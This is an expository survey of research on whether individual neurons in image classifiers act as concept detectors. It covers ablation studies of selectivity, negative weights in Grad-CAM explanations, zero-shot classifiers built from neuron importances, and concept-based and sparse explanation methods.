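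Whether the other methods are wrong depends on what one wants to know. The last column of the table shows that the classifier uses the blinds neuron, since without it a picture of blinds scores as high as a picture of shelves. An explanation of how the network works should therefore mention that neuron, but an explanation of what bookstores look like shouldn't present it as evidence against a bookstore. The covariance is more useful for describing bookstores, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to predict the effect of changing the neuron, because it is positive even though raising the activation lowers the score.

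As a result, according to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a counterfactual explanation may recommend changing a suppressor, which would change the model's output but not the real-world outcome that the model predicts.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), many methods gave importance to suppressors in artificial data designed to contain them. According to the paper, however, the effect of suppressors on real applications is hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields.

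These results are about the inputs to linear models. They apply to the final-layer weights of a network that ends with pooling and a linear layer, because the pooled activations are the inputs to a linear model. However, such a network also learns what its neurons respond to. It could learn a shelf neuron that doesn't respond to blinds, and it wouldn't need a second neuron to correct the first. The analysis shows that a negative weight can arise as a correction, but not how many of the negative weights in an image classifier arise this way.

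### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

The suppressor has influence without association, but a long-running dispute about image classifiers concerns the opposite possibility, that neurons strongly associated with a class have little influence. The dispute began with *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), which measured how selective each neuron was for a class and how much the network's performance dropped when that neuron was removed.

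Their measure, class selectivity, compares a neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, μ_max, with its average activation on all the other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A neuron that is equally active on every class has a selectivity of 0, and one that is active on only one class has a selectivity of 1. If a neuron's average activation is 3 on the class that activates it most and 1 on the rest, its selectivity is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

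Morcos and colleagues then set each neuron's output to zero and recorded how much the error on test images increased. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to increase the error less. Almost all of this correlation came from the early layers. In later layers, which matter most for named neurons, there was no relationship. Results were similar for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

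They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance and might even be harmful. They warned that studying a network through its most selective neurons may be misleading. If removing a neuron that responds only to bookstores makes no difference, it would be hard to justify including that neuron in an explanation of a bookstore prediction.

This conclusion may not apply to concept detectors, for two reasons. The first, which Morcos and colleagues mention, is that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. Four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are furry animals (cats, dogs, deer and horses). A perfect fur detector, equally active on those four and inactive on the other six, would have a selectivity of only (1 − 3/9) / (1 + 3/9) = 0.5.

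The measure also barely reflects a neuron's inactivity on a particular class. A neuron that is equally active on nine of the ten classes and inactive on the tenth has a selectivity of only (1 − 8/9) / (1 + 8/9) = 0.06, even though, with a negative weight, it would be excellent for identifying the tenth class. We therefore can't learn much from the experiment about neurons whose inactivity is informative.

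### The effect on single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed neurons from AlexNet and ResNet-18 networks trained on either ImageNet or a dataset of images from 365 kinds of scene, and measured accuracy for each class separately.

One neuron in the last convolutional layer of the scene AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Another neuron responds to waterfalls, and removing it reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Fountains and hot springs were the next most affected classes.

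Averaging over classes explains most of the apparent contradiction. Each scene class makes up 1/365 of the test images, so losses of 23 and 15 points reduce overall accuracy by only (23 + 15)/365 ≈ 0.1 points. A neuron could be indispensable to one class and still look unimportant in a test like Morcos and colleagues'. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective neurons reduced overall accuracy less, but found that it reduced accuracy more for the worst-affected class.

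For over half of the neurons in that layer, as for the bed neuron, removing that neuron alone made at least one class drop by more than 10 points. Some of this drop could come from picking the worst of 365 classes each time. To check, Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of neurons and again picked the worst class. Removing single neurons had larger effects on particular classes than removing the mixtures did, so picking the worst class can't fully explain the result.

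They also removed several neurons in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced a given class's accuracy most. On average, removing the first five lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

The concepts that a neuron responds to also help predict which class would lose the most accuracy if the neuron were removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this class using only the neuron's IoU scores for labelled concepts. They fitted it to neurons from three separately trained copies of AlexNet and tested it on neurons from two other copies. It predicted the correct class out of 365 for 38.7% of the neurons, about the same as predictions based on class selectivity (38.1%). This is good evidence for a link between concepts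 and classes, though the prediction was wrong for most neurons.

Training affects how strongly a class depends on single neurons. Zhou and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer during each training step. Afterwards, no neuron in that layer was as important to any class. Far fewer neurons matched a concept, and overall accuracy was 2% lower. Single neurons in the layer before became more important, apparently to compensate.

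### Four neurons for ski resorts

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* made the same argument with a VGG-16 trained on the 365 scene classes. For each class, the study ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when each was removed. It used training images for the ranking and other images to measure the effect of removing groups of neurons. Using the same images for both would exaggerate the damage.

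The four most important neurons for "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The study measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from everything else, using balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%:

| Neurons removed | Ski resort against all other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
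| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects. If the network rarely mistakes another scene for a ski resort, the first three figures mean that it recognises about 63%, 28% and 7% of ski resorts.

Other classes behaved similarly. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. Each class therefore gets most of its accuracy from a small group of neurons. Neurons among the top four for many classes also tended to match a concept better than those in the top four for only one class or none. This would make sense if, for example, a neuron that detects snow is useful for every kind of snowy scene.

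Attacks that make the network misclassify a picture by changing it in ways people can't see affected the same neurons. One attack made the network classify a picture of a ski resort as a bedroom. It reduced the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree neurons and increased those of neurons for beds, heads and sofas, although the picture contained none of these. Across 1,000 attacked images, the neurons whose activations changed most were important for the original class or the new one. The attacks also change many other neurons, so they don't isolate the effect of these few, but the results agree with those from removing them.

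The answer to Morcos and colleagues is fairly convincing for positive evidence. These networks do depend on neurons that respond to the things in a scene, which is clearest when classes are examined one at a time. The study ranks neurons by lost accuracy, not by α, so it doesn't show that the neurons with the highest α are the ones a class depends on most.

### Duplicates and replacements

Removing a neuron may have no effect if it has a duplicate, like the two shelf neurons in the Shapley example. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed in 2018 that removing selective neurons one at a time did little damage, but that removing several together gave a different result. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes that result as a sign that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

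Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, showed duplication directly in a small fully connected network for handwritten digits. They removed its neurons one at a time and in pairs. Removing both neurons of one pair made the network misread more than half of the examples of one digit, but it could still read those examples when either neuron remained.

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) found in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* that deleting a selective neuron slightly improved performance, while deleting unselective neurons significantly reduced it. They still don't regard selective neurons as useless, because networks with both kinds of neuron performed better.

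Leavitt and Morcos objected to the whole approach. Removing a neuron from a trained network shows what happens to a network that learned to work with that neuron, but not whether the network had to learn such a neuron. To test this, they added a term to the training objective that either penalised or rewarded the average class selectivity of the convolutional neurons, and compared the resulting networks with networks trained without it.

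| Network and data | Reduction in selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2.0 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | about 3-fold | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 20-fold | about −2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | about −1 point |

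When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity in the ResNet-18, even the weakest reward they tried lowered accuracy, and a strong one reduced it from about 52% to about 25%. They conclude that class-selective neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

The penalty might have only moved selectivity from single neurons into mixtures of neurons. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures. In most layers, even these were less selective after training with the penalty, so the selectivity had not just moved. But in the last two convolutional layers, where researchers usually look for concept detectors, Leavitt and Morcos found nearly the same maximum selectivity with and without the penalty. Information about classes may therefore still be available in those layers, even when single neurons are no longer selective for them.

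This is consistent with the results for beds and ski resorts. A network can learn from the start to work without selective neurons, but one that has learned a bed neuron may still need it to recognise bedrooms. Only the second point is relevant to explaining a particular trained network.

Meyes and colleagues saw a similar difference in a VGG-19. They repeatedly removed a random quarter of the filters in one layer, retraining the later layers each time. In each of the two layers they tested, the network's top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among its five best guesses) ended up within four points of the original with only about 20% of the filters left. Accuracy fell immediately after each removal, but other neurons could compensate after retraining.

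The value of selectivity may also depend on the stage of training and on what one measures. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity matters for learning in the early epochs (passes through the training images). It also cites later work by Leavitt and Morcos, in which rewarding selectivity made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks, and penalising it made them more resistant to natural disturbances in the images.

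### Classes that improve without a neuron

The experiments so far have mostly been about neurons that help a class. If a negative weight means that a neuron counts against a class, we might expect the network to recognise some classes better without that neuron, and those classes to be related to the neuron's concept. For example, removing the bed neuron might help the network recognise rooms that people distinguish from bedrooms by the lack of a bed.

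Zhou and colleagues found that removing a neuron improved results for a few classes. The paper doesn't list these classes because the gains were slight and the classes had no meaningful relation to what the neuron responded to.

According to Leavitt and Morcos, these gains in other classes often compensate for the losses and leave overall accuracy unchanged. The small overall loss from removing the bed neuron can be explained without such compensation, because averaging over 365 classes is enough to make it small. Some of the gains may also be chance. Each scene class had 200 test images, so two more correct answers raise its accuracy by one percentage point, and the largest gain among hundreds of classes is likely to be partly luck.

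The lack of related classes is only weak evidence against the third premise of the Grad-CAM rule, because accuracy on a class's own images is a poor measure of the effect of negative weights. The bed neuron may have a large negative weight for "waterfall", but it is mostly inactive on pictures of waterfalls, so removing it can't help the network recognise them.

The negative weight takes effect on pictures where the neuron is active, and these mostly belong to other classes. In the toy classifier, take a picture of a waterfall with activations of 1 for water, 0.6 for shelf (perhaps because of layered rock) and 0 for sky:

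| | Bookstore | Library | Waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the water neuron | 0.2 | −0.1 | 2.4 |
| Without it | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

Without the water neuron, the network labels the waterfall a bookstore. The waterfall score goes from 2.2 above the bookstore score to 1.8 below it, a change of 4. Three quarters of this change comes from the neuron's positive weight for waterfall and one quarter from its negative weight for bookstore. In an ablation study, the whole effect would appear as a loss for the waterfall class. The 50 points that the real waterfall class lost may also include the effects of negative weights for other classes.

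Removing a neuron can also improve accuracy on a class whose weight for that neuron isn't negative, if the neuron raises a rival class's score by more, as the shelf neuron did with library and bookstore. Suppose a bed neuron has a weight of 2 for bedroom and 1.5 for hospital room, and an activation of 2 on a picture of a hospital room. The other neurons add 0.5 to the bedroom score and 1.2 to the hospital-room score. The totals are 4.5 for bedroom and 4.2 for hospital room, so the network classifies the picture as a bedroom. Without the bed neuron, the scores are 0.5 and 1.2, and the network classifies it correctly.

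Gains of this kind should occur in classes related to the neuron's concept, so it is a little surprising that Zhou and colleagues didn't notice any. Related classes may usually lose more from the missing evidence than they gain from a weaker rival. The gains in unrelated classes could come from pictures that activate the neuron without containing its concept, which would fit the high false-alarm rates in other studies. We can't tell without a list of the classes and the neuron's activations on them.

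Larger gains occur when neurons are active on many classes. Meyes and colleagues removed one neuron from their digit network, which had only 20 neurons in its first hidden layer. Overall accuracy fell by 25.4 points, while accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7 points. They think the network may have learned to get a few examples of one digit wrong because that let it get many more of the others right. Removing groups of similar filters from the VGG-19 also improved accuracy on some classes.

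But a higher accuracy on fives doesn't necessarily mean that the network got better at recognising them, because a network that labelled every digit a 5 would get all the fives right. Accuracy on bookstores can be misleading in the same way when the blinds neuron is removed. If any score above 0.5 counts as a bookstore, the classifier still recognises every picture with shelves, and their scores rise, but it now also misclassifies pictures of blinds as bookstores.

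Balanced accuracy includes such mistakes but gives them little weight when a class is rare. The ski-resort study had 100 test images per class, so 36,400 images did not show ski resorts. If removing a neuron raised the share of those images labelled "ski resort" from 0.1% to 1%, the network would mislabel about 330 more of them, over three times the number of real ski resorts. Balanced accuracy would fall by only 0.45 points. A neuron that prevented all those mistakes would therefore rank far below one that helped the network recognise 5% more of the real ski resorts.

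*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* also finds that the neurons important to a class are mostly positively correlated with it. This is weak evidence that networks recognise scenes mainly by what they contain, because the ranking favours neurons that are active on the class's own pictures. It would probably look much the same in a network that also relied heavily on what scenes lack. The study also found that removing the least important neurons can improve a class's accuracy, which suggests that some neurons hinder recognition of the class. However, it removed these neurons as a group and doesn't report what they respond to.

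A fairer test of a negative weight would use the pictures on which the neuron is active. It would remove the neuron, measure how much the score of the negatively weighted class rises on those pictures, and count how many the network now wrongly assigns to that class.

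## Explaining a decision by naming its most positive and most negative neurons

Selvaraju and colleagues use the rule about signs to explain in words the decisions of a VGG-16 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They name the neurons of the last convolutional layer with Network Dissection, discard names with an IoU below 0.05, and report the five names with the highest importance α for the predicted class and the five with the lowest. The cut-off is only slightly stricter than Network Dissection's own 0.04, and a "book" neuron can pass it even if nine tenths of its active region lies outside the books.

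### Four explanations

The positive names for the bookstore photograph include "book" and "shelf", and the negative names include "road", "water", "sky" and "car". For a waterfall, the positive names include "water" and "stratified", a texture label for layered surfaces. These names are about what one would expect.

In the third example, the network predicts "rope bridge" for a picture without any rope. The most important neurons include "water" and "bridge", which Selvaraju and colleagues consider reasonable evidence for the predicted class. These names make the mistake easier to understand, but they don't explain why the network chose a rope bridge over another kind of bridge, since water and a bridge would presumably support both. To explain that choice, one would have to compare the neurons' importances for the two classes.

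In the fourth example, the network labels a picture "elevator door". The Grad-CAM heat map correctly highlights the door, but the word "door" is missing from the explanation because none of the neurons that detect doors reached an IoU of 0.05. The explanation leaves out what is probably the main evidence, and a reader who saw only the names wouldn't know that anything was missing. A lower cut-off would have included the door neurons, but also more names that fit their neurons badly.

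These are selected examples, with more in an appendix, and the paper doesn't measure how often the names are right. It reports studies with people only for the heat maps, not for the lists of names. In one, 54 online workers compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, a less accurate network, using each network's explanation of the same correct prediction. On a scale where 1 means "slightly more reliable", they rated VGG-16 higher by 1.27 points when Grad-CAM was combined with guided backpropagation, and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone.

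### The bookstore's negative list

Selvaraju and colleagues describe sky, road, water and cars as things that don't occur in pictures of bookstores. If the four neurons are inactive on this photograph, none of them lowered its "bookstore" score. The negative list only shows that slightly higher activations in them would lower the score.

Another bookstore image would probably get much the same names for its most negative neurons, since neuron importances vary little within a class. Sky, roads and cars should also count against most other indoor scenes, so their absence would barely help distinguish a bookstore from a library.

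Sorting the neurons by contribution instead of importance would give a list that depends more on the picture. On the toy classifier's test image, "water" comes last by importance, but "sky" comes last by contribution because the water neuron is inactive. Sorting by contribution would be more useful for, say, a photograph of a bookstall in the street, where the sky might explain why the network was unsure.

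### Building classifiers from descriptions

In *Choose Your Neuron*, Selvaraju and colleagues use neuron importances to create classifiers for classes without any training images. Their method, Neuron Importance-Aware Weight Transfer (NIWT), is based on the idea that if neurons detect concepts, a person's description of a new class in terms of concepts should indicate which neurons matter for that class.

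They tested it on two datasets. AWA2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 animal species, each described by 85 attributes, and CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, described by 312 attributes such as the colour of the throat or wings. The network trains on images of some species, the seen classes. For the other species, the unseen classes, it gets only the attributes. The method works as follows:

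1. For each training image, calculate the importance of every neuron in one layer for the image's own class. This gives a list of numbers called an importance vector.
2. Learn a linear map that predicts these vectors from the attributes of the classes.
3. Apply the map to the attributes of an unseen class to predict its importance vector.
4. Add an output for that class to the network, starting with random weights, and adjust the weights until the true importance vector points in the same direction as the predicted one.

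Suppose a layer has a stripe neuron and a water neuron. The tiger is striped but not aquatic and has importances of (2, −1), while the dolphin is aquatic but not striped and has importances of (−1, 2). The linear map then assigns (2, −1) to "striped" and (−1, 2) to "aquatic". A clownfish is both, so its predicted vector is the sum, (1, 1). The new output should therefore respond to both stripes and water.

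In a network with pooling and a linear layer, the fourth step would be trivial, because the importances are proportional to the weights and one could simply copy them. VGG-16 has fully connected layers in between, so the new weights have to be found by gradient descent. The training objective is to minimise

1 − (â · a) / (|â| × |a|) + λ × |w − w̄|

where a is the predicted importance vector, â is the true one, w contains the weights of the new output, and w̄ is the average weight vector of the seen classes. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two importance vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so negative importances count as much as positive ones. The cosine ignores the length of the vectors, and the last term keeps the new weights at a similar scale to the old ones.

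### Results on unseen species

In the test, the network has to choose among all the species, seen and unseen. Accuracy on the unseen classes, u, is usually much lower than accuracy on the seen ones, s. Their harmonic mean, 2us/(u + s), is low if either is low. The table shows the results in percent for networks fine-tuned on the seen classes. The last column shows the higher of the harmonic means from two existing methods.

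| Network | Dataset | Unseen | Seen | Harmonic mean | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | AWA2 | 35.3 | 75.5 | 48.1 | 38.2 |
| VGG-16 | CUB | 31.5 | 44.9 | 37.0 | 36.0 |
| ResNet-101 | AWA2 | 42.3 | 38.8 | 40.5 | 34.9 |
| ResNet-101 | CUB | 20.7 | 41.8 | 27.7 | 34.5 |

The two results for VGG-16 were the best reported at the time. NIWT was less successful with ResNet-101, where it lost clearly to the existing methods on birds. It also lost in all four cases when only the networks' final weights had been trained on the seen classes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NIWT, because Selvaraju and colleagues tuned the rival methods' settings on the test images to get an upper bound on their performance. Still, NIWT's success seems to depend a good deal on the network and its training, since it won in only three of the eight cases.

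NIWT also works with ordinary sentences in place of attributes, but less well. With captions of the bird photographs, the harmonic mean on CUB was 23.6 for VGG-16 and 23.8 for ResNet-101.

### What NIWT shows about concepts

The results are good evidence that neuron importances are related to properties people can name. VGG-16 identified the right species, from 200 options, in 31.5% of the photographs of unseen birds. That would hardly be possible if a bird's attributes were unrelated to which neurons matter for recognising it.

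The choice of layer also matters. On AWA2, the harmonic mean was 48.1 with importances from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, 39.3 and 35.5 with two earlier ones, and around 20 with the earliest. It was only 1 with the last fully connected layer before the output, where the importances are the weights of the new output and the method has to predict them directly from the attributes. Selvaraju and colleagues take this result as support for working with concepts in earlier layers, but they note that a linear map may be too simple to predict the weights.

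The predicted importances are rough. Their rank correlation with the true importances was 0.2 to 0.5 for seen classes that the researchers held out when fitting the map. The fourth step apparently tolerates large errors. In a separate experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues added random noise to the true importances of seen classes and tried to recover the class weights from them. Accuracy fell only slightly, even when the noise was ten times as large as the average importance vector. A working classifier is therefore weak evidence that the map gets the sign right for any particular neuron.

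The method also doesn't need single neurons to detect concepts. Suppose we replaced the neurons with the rotated mixtures from Bau and colleagues' experiment and adjusted the next layer to compensate. The importance vectors would rotate together, so the angles between them would stay the same, and the linear map could include the rotation. NIWT should work about as well, although most of the mixtures would no longer match a concept. NIWT's success supports the idea that attributes correspond to directions in the layer, but it can't show that those directions are single neurons.

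On the third premise of the Grad-CAM rule, the training objective includes negative importances, but the paper doesn't report results without them. One could test their effect by setting all negative values in the predicted vectors to zero and measuring how much accuracy falls.

### Attributes as explanations

Selvaraju and colleagues also learn a map from importances back to attributes. For a given prediction, they apply this map to the importance vector and list the attributes with the highest scores. For example, a correctly classified yellow-headed blackbird gets "has throat color yellow" and "has wing color black". On CUB with VGG-16, these lists contained 83.9% of the dataset's attributes for the bird.

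This shows that the lists describe the birds well, but not that the network relied on the listed attributes. The importance vector is highly specific to the class, and the map learned to connect such vectors with the attributes of their classes. The map could therefore describe the species correctly even if the network had recognised the bird by something else, such as its usual background. The paper also gives no baseline, and a list of attributes common to most birds might already be fairly accurate. The explanations include only the highest-scoring attributes, so they have no counterpart to the negative half of the Grad-CAM lists.

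Selvaraju and colleagues use the same map to name neurons. They feed in a vector with a 1 for the neuron and 0 for all the others, and name the neuron after the attribute with the highest score. Unlike Network Dissection, this method doesn't look at what activates the neuron. A neuron is named "yellow throat" if it tends to matter for species with yellow throats. This makes the second premise of the rule almost true by construction, because the name already reflects a positive importance for classes with that attribute. Whether the neuron responds to yellow throats still has to be checked.

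Selvaraju and colleagues show activation maps for a few neurons, and in many of the maps the active region matches the neuron's name. In some misclassified pictures, however, the neurons are active on a generally yellowish area rather than on the body part they are named for. A name like "yellow throat" may be too specific for a neuron that responds to yellow.

### Breaking a class into concepts

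A different solution to the naming problem is to stop naming neurons and name directions instead. Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, start with the weights that connect the last layer's neurons to a class, and write this weight vector as a sum of concept directions:

w = s₁ × q₁ + s₂ × q₂ + … + r

Each q is a direction for one concept, each s is the amount of that concept in the class, and r is the residual, the part that the concepts don't cover. The method finds the directions by training a separate linear classifier for each of 660 objects and object parts in Broden. It then adds concepts to the sum one at a time, always choosing the one that reduces the residual most. For networks that end in something other than a single linear layer, the same procedure can split up the vector of Grad-CAM importances.

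Multiplying each term by the activations gives each concept's contribution to the class score. For a picture of a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 21.0% of the score, "palm" 7.6% and "tail" 6.6%. The residual, which is the part not explained by any named concept, was 46.0%. For a ResNet-50, the residual averaged 65.9% over all scene classes. That is a serious limitation, but readers can see how much is unexplained, which they couldn't in the Grad-CAM explanation of the elevator door.

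Zhou and colleagues allow only positive amounts of a concept, because they think people find the negation of a concept harder to understand. An example with the toy classifier shows where the negative evidence goes. The bookstore weights are 2 for shelf, −1 for water and −0.5 for sky. Suppose the only two concepts available are "book", with the direction (0.8, 0, −0.6), and "pond", with the direction (0, 1, 0). The best amount of "book" is 0.8 × 2 + (−0.6) × (−0.5) = 1.9. The best amount of "pond" would be −1, which the method doesn't allow, so the negative weight for water ends up in the residual:

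| | Shelf | Water | Sky | Contribution on the test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Book" × 1.9 | 1.52 | 0 | −1.14 | 2.05 |
| Residual | 0.48 | −1 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Bookstore weights | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 2.90 |

Some weights inside the concepts are still negative. The "book" direction has a negative weight for sky, perhaps because books are rarely seen against the sky. On a picture with a sky activation of 1 and a shelf activation of 0.5, "book" contributes 1.9 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.38, which lowers the bookstore score because the picture doesn't look like one with books. The method can therefore count the lack of an expected concept against a class, but it can't count the lack of a concept that doesn't fit the class, such as a pond, in the class's favour.

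Zhou and colleagues showed online workers two explanations of the same prediction by the same network and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, which was more reasonable. For each network and pair of methods, they collected 200 ratings from at least 40 workers. On average, the workers preferred their concept explanations to heat maps from Grad-CAM and its predecessor, CAM, and to a list of single neurons with names from Network Dissection, sorted by contribution.

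That list is close to the positive half of a Grad-CAM explanation in words, so this is some evidence that named neurons are not the best choice. But people may find an explanation reasonable because it matches their expectations, whether or not it describes the network accurately. In one of the paper's examples, a VGG-16 correctly recognised a crosswalk partly because of a concept labelled "airplane", so an accurate explanation of that prediction should look unreasonable.

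A second experiment partly avoids this problem. The workers compared two networks that made the same prediction, both explained by the same method. With the concept explanations, they rated ResNet-50 as more reasonable than three less accurate networks, so the explanations helped them identify the better network. The improvement over Grad-CAM heat maps was marginal at best.

### Fewer weights

In a layer of 512 neurons, the ten named in an explanation may account for only a small part of a class score. One solution is to change the network so that each class depends on only a few neurons. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) does this by keeping the earlier layers and fitting a new final layer in which most weights are zero.

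It does this with an elastic net, which penalises both the absolute values and the squares of the weights during fitting. In the simplest case, where the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the penalty on absolute values moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.6, the bookstore weights of 2, −1 and −0.5 become 1.4, −0.4 and 0. The sky neuron drops out of the explanation, and the water neuron's weight stays negative.

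An elastic net penalises positive and negative weights equally, so negative evidence can stay in the explanation. This evidence may be easier to interpret than in an ordinary network. If a neuron has a weight of zero for nearly all classes and a negative weight for one, it lowers that class's score relative to almost all the others. The few remaining contributions also add up to the whole score, apart from the bias. However, the explanation describes the network with the new layer, which may make different predictions from the original, and the neurons are no easier to name.

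*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* concludes that sparse linear layers can make networks easier to debug. In its experiments, people were asked to predict what the model would do, detect spurious correlations, and make sense of misclassifications. Tasks like these test an explanation better than asking whether it seems reasonable. They could also be used to test the Grad-CAM rule, with one group seeing only the positive names and another seeing both lists. If the second group predicted the network's behaviour no better, the negative names would not be much use.

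### Deleting neurons by name

An explanation can also be useful if it helps to repair a network. Hernandez and colleagues tried this with MILAN, their method for describing neurons in open-ended phrases. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 pictures each, and wrote the name of the correct class in the corner of half the pictures. The network could therefore learn to rely on the written label instead of recognising the object. Accuracy was 58.8% on test pictures with random, usually wrong labels, compared with 69.9% without any writing.

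MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Hernandez and colleagues switched off each of the 300 separately to measure how much accuracy fell on ordinary validation pictures. They then deleted the neurons cumulatively, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy least. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the pictures with misleading writing had risen by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the loss the writing had caused.

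The number 13 comes from looking at the misleading pictures, which wouldn't be available in practice. Using only ordinary validation pictures to decide when to stop would have led to deleting eight neurons and gaining 3.1 points. Applying the same procedure to all neurons, whatever their descriptions, gained less than one point, so the descriptions contributed something that the accuracy measurements alone did not.

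The experiment doesn't use signed importances. A neuron that responds to the word "truck" probably raises the truck score and lowers some of the other nine scores. On a picture of an airliner with "truck" written in the corner, both effects favour the wrong answer. Deleting the neuron removes both, so we can't tell from the result how much of the harm came from each. The researchers also didn't study users, though the descriptions helped them choose which neurons to try.

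Another test by Hernandez and colleagues does use a neuron's weights. MILAN described one neuron in a ResNet-18 as "animals, vehicles, and vases", and its weights strongly favoured the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When the researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network predicted "amphibian". ImageNet's "amphibian" class consists of amphibious vehicles, so the mistake is less strange than it sounds. The researchers present it as a confusion between vehicles and animals, which suggests that class names can mislead people just as neuron names can.

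### Groups of neurons

If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, its activation alone doesn't show which is in the picture. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) therefore explains networks by groups of neurons. It starts from a class score and looks for the neurons in the previous layer that matter most to it, usually 16, then does the same for each of those neurons, and so on back through the network. In each layer, it groups neurons if the image patches that activate them most strongly produce similar activations, and GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, names what the patches have in common.

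To check whether a picture contains the concept a group of neurons detects, the method divides each neuron's activation by its highest recorded value and takes the geometric mean over the group. For three neurons at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the result is 0.87. If the third neuron is at 0.01 instead, the result drops to 0.19, so one neuron responding to the wrong thing is not enough to suggest that the concept is present.

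Cao and colleagues used NeurFlow to investigate why a ResNet-50 sometimes labels pictures "bee" when they contain none. Earlier work based on image captions had suggested that the network associates flower petals with bees. With NeurFlow, the researchers found one group of neurons for pink petals, one for green backgrounds and one for bees. Most of the pictures wrongly labelled "bee" had high values for petals and green backgrounds. When the researchers switched off these two groups, the network no longer predicted "bee", whereas switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

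They also checked the names by finding the pictures whose bee score fell most when a group of neurons was switched off, and these pictures did show the group's concept. This tests the second premise of the Grad-CAM rule fairly directly, with groups in place of single neurons. Because the test switches off neurons rather than removing the petals from the picture, it still relies on the group responding to petals and little else. The tests are of the network and don't measure whether the explanations help other people find such errors.

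This method selects neurons by the absolute size of their importance, but it keeps the sign of each connection between two neurons when it adds up the connections between groups. If one neuron in a group has a connection of 0.3 and another has −0.3, the two cancel and the group as a whole seems to have no effect.

The method would also miss the car and road neurons on the bookstore's negative list if they are inactive on bookstore pictures, even if activating them would strongly lower the bookstore score. It measures importance by integrated gradients, starting from an activation of zero, so a neuron that is inactive on a patch gets zero importance for that patch. All the patches for a class come from pictures that the network assigns to that class.
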